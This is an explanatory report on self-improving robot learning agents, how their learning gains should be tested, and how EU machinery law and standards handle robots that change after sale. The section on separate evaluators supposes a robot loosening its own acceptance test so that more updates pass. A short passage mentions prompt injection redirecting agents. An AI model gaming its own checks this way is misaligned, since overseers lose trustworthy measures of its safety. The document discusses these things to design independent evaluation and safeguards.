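The agents tried more than 80 ideas for inserting pins in about three hours. The most helpful, a penalty for moving too far from the demonstrations, raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. However, the timeline on the project's web page, NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, lists a gain of 12.5 points from "re-evaluate". If this means testing an existing policy again, then retesting alone changed the measured success rate by more than any single idea did.

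Using eight robots instead of one reduced the time to near-perfect pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But the eight robots together used more than five hours of robot time, and token use grew faster than the number of robots.

People did not have to approve each experiment. The grippers had a force limit, and any movement outside the safe region ended the attempt as a failure. The agents could run commands without approval and had unrestricted internet access, though they worked inside a restricted software environment. Zhou and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in outside text can redirect such an agent, so it should not be able to change the safety requirements or disable the stop mechanism.

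### Are written skills easier to check and undo than new weights?

A person can read an entry in ASPIRE's library and notice, for example, that it would make the robot approach a table from a side where people usually stand. Training a policy instead changes its weights, or parameters, and engineers cannot predict what the robot will do by reading them, so they have to run tests.

Written skills are also easier to remove one at a time, because the owner can delete a single entry and keep the rest. If a skill is stored in the robot's weights, the owner can restore a saved version or remove an add-on module, but this also removes everything else the robot learned in the same update.

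Even so, reading an entry isn't enough to predict what the robot will do, because its behavior also depends on when and how the language model applies the entry. A new version of the model may use the same text differently. Deleting an entry leaves behind any programs and later skills based on it, so the owner needs a record of those programs and skills and has to test the robot again after the deletion.

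ENPIRE combines both kinds of change. Its training code is readable, and Git can restore any earlier version, but the code often produces a policy made of weights. Restoring the old code does not change a policy already trained, so the owner also has to restore the matching policy.

### Six levels of self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues rate systems from L0 to L5 by what changes and whether the benefit extends to other tasks. Two tasks count as different if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking it up from a counter, but opening a cabinet to get the cup is a different task.

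The examples below follow from these criteria and the results described above.

| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | It makes no lasting improvement by itself, or depends on people's corrections or labels | The phone-packing fleet |
| L1 | It improves how it performs the task it practised | FIND |
| L2 | It also changes its learning procedure, with a gain on the same task | ENPIRE inserting pins |
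| L3 | It improves how it performs tasks, with a gain on different tasks | ASPIRE using skills from short tasks on longer ones |
| L4 | It also changes its learning procedure, with a gain on different tasks | No clear example among the systems described here |
| L5 | It meets L4, and independent tests show that each new learning procedure produces better improvements than the last | None |

A robot at a higher level is not necessarily more successful or safer. The phone-packing fleet is at L0 and succeeded in 98.3% of single attempts, while ASPIRE reached L3 and had a success rate of about 31% on the longer tasks.

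ENPIRE comes closest to L4. Its agents summarized what they had learned from inserting pins, and other agents used the summary when working on inserting graphics cards. But both jobs consist of grasping a part and inserting it, so they may count as the same task on this scale.

### How to test whether the learning has improved

Suppose a robot's success rate rises from 60% to 70% in one round of learning. The robot then revises its learning procedure, and the next round raises the rate to 84%. The second gain is larger, but the robot also began that round with a better policy and more recordings, so the new procedure may have contributed nothing.

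To compare a new learning procedure fairly with the old one, engineers make two copies of the robot's software at 60%, with the same recordings, and give each copy the same robot time and computing. One copy learns with the old procedure and the other with the new one. If the first reaches 70% on independent tests and the second reaches 76%, the new procedure produced more improvement. To meet L5, the system must make and keep such revisions to its learning procedure itself, and each revision must beat the one before it across different tasks.

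The safety rules, reset conditions and human supervision also have to match. Otherwise, a procedure could appear to learn faster only because the robot took more risks or received more help.

By the formula for comparing two policies, this test takes about 860 rollouts with each policy to tell a 70% success rate from a 76% one. Learning runs also differ by chance, so engineers have to repeat them. In FIND's five runs, the final success rates, as judged by the vision-language model, had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. With that much variation and five runs per procedure, a six-point gap would be only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

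In the research they surveyed, Zhou and colleagues found no system that had passed such a test. ENPIRE's rising success rate is not enough to show that it improved the way it learned, because its agents could reuse data and partly trained policies from earlier ideas, which often gave later ideas a better start. ASPIRE compared libraries of different sizes on the same tasks, but the larger libraries gave the robot more knowledge without changing how it learned.

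### Why a separate evaluator has to judge the acceptance test

A robot that can revise its learning procedure might also revise its acceptance test. Suppose the original test requires the lid of a phone box to stay shut for five seconds, and the revised test requires it to be shut only for an instant. More updates would pass, so the robot would seem to be improving faster, even if more boxes were coming open.

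An independent evaluator compares the old and new tests by their results. Two copies of the system start from the same policy. One keeps the updates that pass the old test, and the other keeps those that pass the new test. The evaluator then scores both copies using tasks and criteria that the robot can't read, train on or change. If the first copy packs 92% of the boxes correctly and the second packs 85%, the new test is worse, no matter how many updates it accepted.

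The evaluator also needs new tasks as the robot's work expands, but scoring 80% on a harder set is a better result than scoring 80% on the old one. To compare versions of the robot, engineers can retest the earlier versions on the new set or keep some tasks unchanged.

A second program is not always an adequate judge, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. ASPIRE's fresh agent can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the repair, although the final scores come from separate simulated tests. ENPIRE's agents cannot loosen the success check, but they spend hours trying to raise the score it gives, and the published success rates appear to come from the same check. Of the three, FIND separates evaluation from training most clearly, because people judged its test rollouts and kept those results out of the training data.

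## What do law and safety standards require of a machine that changes after sale?

A safety certificate describes a machine as it was when it was assessed. That is enough for a press or a conveyor, because it keeps working the same way after it leaves the factory. A robot that learns in a customer's warehouse may move differently a month later, and any part of the assessment that relied on how it moved would be out of date. Repeating the assessment after every update is hardly possible when some fleets receive new policies within minutes.

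The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains rules for machines that change after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robots that companies sell in the EU or build for their own use there. It exempts machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it would not cover many of the experiments described earlier.

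### What counts as "self-evolving"?

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but its 38 definitions don't include that phrase. On a narrow reading, it means machines that go on learning after sale. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, published by the testing company Intertek (2025), argues that the phrase covers any system with the capacity to adapt, so even a model trained in advance may count. This broader reading could cover far more machines, because most machine-learning models have fixed parameters once they are in use, as Intertek acknowledges. Intertek sells assessments, and its reading would require more of them.

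Official guidance hasn't settled the question. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* noted a "wide variety of positions" on safety functions that use AI. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters of its own guide by November, but the group had not agreed on the AI chapter. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding.

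A robot that keeps learning at work counts as self-evolving under either reading. The dispute matters more for a frozen neural network, such as one that detects people near the robot.

### Which parts need an outside assessor?

Learning triggers an outside assessment only if the part that learns also performs a safety function, meaning one that protects against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A notified body, an organization that an EU member state has designated to check products, carries out the assessment. Makers can assess some safety parts themselves if they follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognizes as a way to meet its legal requirements.

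| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learning policy with no safety function | The maker |
| Fixed safety controller or fixed person detector | The maker, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety function that uses machine learning | Always a notified body |

On Intertek's reading, a frozen neural network that detects people would move from the second row to the third.

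Makers may have to wait to use the exemption in the second row. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission will recognize them with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A standard on protecting control software from tampering was due only in October 2026. Many position papers asked the Commission to delay the tampering rules, but in April it did not expect to do so.

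*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits the assessment to the embedded learning system, so an outside assessor doesn't have to assess the whole robot just because its person detector learns. A type-examination certificate, which approves one design, lasts at most five years.

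### Limits on learning, and the records a robot must keep

The European Union's regulation does not forbid learning after sale. It sets these conditions:

- **Foreseeing change.** Before sale, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the way the robot is meant to evolve.
- **Protected settings.** Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
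- **A defined space.** The control system must not let a self-evolving robot act outside its defined task and movement space.
- **Correction.** People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.
- **Records.** The robot must allow data on the decisions of its safety software to be kept for one year, and a log of interventions and safety software versions for five.

The condition on settings is strict because it depends on what a change *could* lead to, and no acceptance test can show that a new policy will never do something dangerous. A maker can meet the condition more easily by keeping the safety settings where the learning process cannot change them.

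The limit to a defined task suits a robot like FIND, which has a fixed library, better than one like AutoRT, which got its tasks from a language model.

The one-year and five-year periods apply to safety software, not to every policy. The robot must also collect evidence of any modification to its installed software, but the regulation sets no retention period for that evidence. An owner has good reason to keep it as long, because accident investigators would need to know which policy was running.

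The regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Several of the learning methods described earlier depend on a person watching a robot for hours, ready to take over. A maker that planned to sell a robot needing this supervision would have to show that it had reduced the strain on the operator as far as possible.

### When does an update make the owner a manufacturer?

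Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. The only exception is for non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use. A physical or digital change is substantial only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
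3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse owner trains a robot to throw parcels into a chute instead of placing them. The maker never planned for throwing, and a parcel could hit someone, so the area needs a gate that stops the robot when it opens. If connecting the gate means changing the safety control system, the training is a substantial modification and the owner becomes the manufacturer. It would not be a substantial modification if the maker had planned for throwing and included it in the original risk assessment.

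The definition of "substantial" is a poor test of whether an update is safe. An unplanned update that makes an arm hit a shelf twice as often increases a risk, but it does not count as substantial unless someone needs to add a guard or strengthen something.

It is also unclear who counts as having modified a robot when the change is something the robot learned. The duty falls on the person or company that "carries out" the modification. If the maker trains the policy on its own servers and sends it out, that is presumably the maker. If the robot learns on site from corrections by the owner's staff, it is less obvious who is responsible. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" on substantial modification in April, and none of the four chapters released since then is about that topic.

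### How the AI Act now fits in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes some safety components of machines. Makers of these components faced overlapping requirements under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the overlap. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover areas including risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

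Industry had asked for this. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued that regulated products should meet AI requirements through the laws for their own sector. Safety bodies were more guarded. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standards, says the machinery change was introduced at short notice and was disputed for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, accepts that lawmakers meant to reorganize the duties rather than remove them, but says the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until the additions apply, a learning safety function has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's own, shorter list of requirements.

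Makers of learning robots may also lose a useful rule in the AI Act. Under that rule, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker set out in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The Commission has to carry over the requirement to document planned changes, but it does not have to carry over the article containing this rule. Makers might therefore have to describe future updates without a clear assurance that this spares them a new assessment. They would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's phrase "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", which does not specify how detailed a plan must be.

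### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. OEM Magazine reports that it spells out functional safety requirements, which concern how dependably a safety function must work. The new edition also includes the formerly separate rules for robots that work beside people, and adds cybersecurity requirements and new robot classes. ISO (2025) treats the robot in Part 1 as "an incomplete machine", since the hazards also depend on the gripper, the load and the layout of the workplace. Part 2 covers putting the robot into its workplace. Neither the scope of Part 1 nor the summary of the changes mentions learning after installation.

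Robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids, do not yet have a finished safety standard for industrial use. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, and its scope depends on how a robot balances and moves, not on whether it learns.

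A maker can use ISO 10218 to show that a fixed safety function is dependable enough, but has no comparable guidance for one that changes.

### Approving a plan for change in advance

Medical regulators in the United States have a procedure that robot makers could copy. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The ordinary rules still apply to any change outside the plan.

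The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but a plan for one could look like this. The robot and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry for a container-lifting robot |
|---|---|
| What may change | The policy's choice of grasp and arm path, for containers up to 15 kg |
| What may not change | The safety controller, its speed and force limits, the person detector, the emergency stop and the work area |
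| Training data | Labelled rollouts from robots of the same model, excluding any with a known sensor fault |
| Test before release | 3,000 lifts without a drop, spread over ten robots that supplied no training data |
| Release | Two robots for a week, then 20, then the whole fleet |
| What stops an update | Any contact with a person above the force limit, or 20 safety stops in a day on the two trial robots |
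| What needs a new assessment | Heavier containers, a new gripper, a higher speed limit or work outside the marked area |

If the two trial robots make 9,000 lifts a day and the old policy causes one safety stop per 1,000 lifts, they average nine stops a day. If stops occur independently, an update that leaves this rate unchanged would reach the stopping rule's threshold of 20 stops on only about one day in 900. An update that doubles the rate would reach it on about 35% of days, so the rule would catch the update within the trial week about 95% of the time.

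The FDA reviews the plan for a medical device before the maker can use it. Under the Machinery Regulation, if a robot's policy has no safety function, the maker would both write the plan and judge whether it is good enough.

### Two designs under the same rules

This robot could be built in two ways. In the first, the policy learns, but a fixed, certified safety controller filters its commands at runtime before they reach the motors. The controller limits the arm to 0.5 m/s whenever someone is within two meters, whatever the policy commands. In the second, the camera system that detects people keeps learning from what it sees in the warehouse, and the robot slows down only when that system detects someone.

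The first design is easier to approve because the evidence about the controller doesn't depend on the policy. The maker or a notified body assesses the controller once, and that assessment stays valid however many times the policy changes.

In the second design, every update changes the part that protects people. A notified body must assess that part, and under the type-examination route the maker needs further approval for changes that may affect whether the design still meets the requirements. Testing is also much harder. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than one approaching person in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 test approaches without a miss. Weekly updates would require more than 1.5 million test approaches a year. Replaying recorded video would make this practical, but reusing the same recordings gradually weakens the test.

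A maker could use a learning detector only to add caution. The detector could slow the robot earlier than the fixed controller would, but never raise the controller's limits. If the detector failed, the fixed protection would remain, so the detector arguably wouldn't be ensuring a safety function.

In the first design, preventing some hazards still depends on the policy. The regulation requires that nothing the robot holds falls, and a controller that limits speed and force can't detect whether a grasp is secure. An update can also make the stopping distances set in the controller too short for the load, for example if the policy learns to lift two containers at once. The maker therefore has to keep people out from under the load, measure the weight in the gripper, or test each new policy for these hazards.

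For a humanoid, the two designs are hard to separate. The regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but a standing humanoid would then fall over. The regulation also permits a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state, which a standing humanoid can do only by continuing to balance. A learned policy that does the balancing is arguably performing a safety function, and if it keeps learning after sale, it would need a notified body's assessment.
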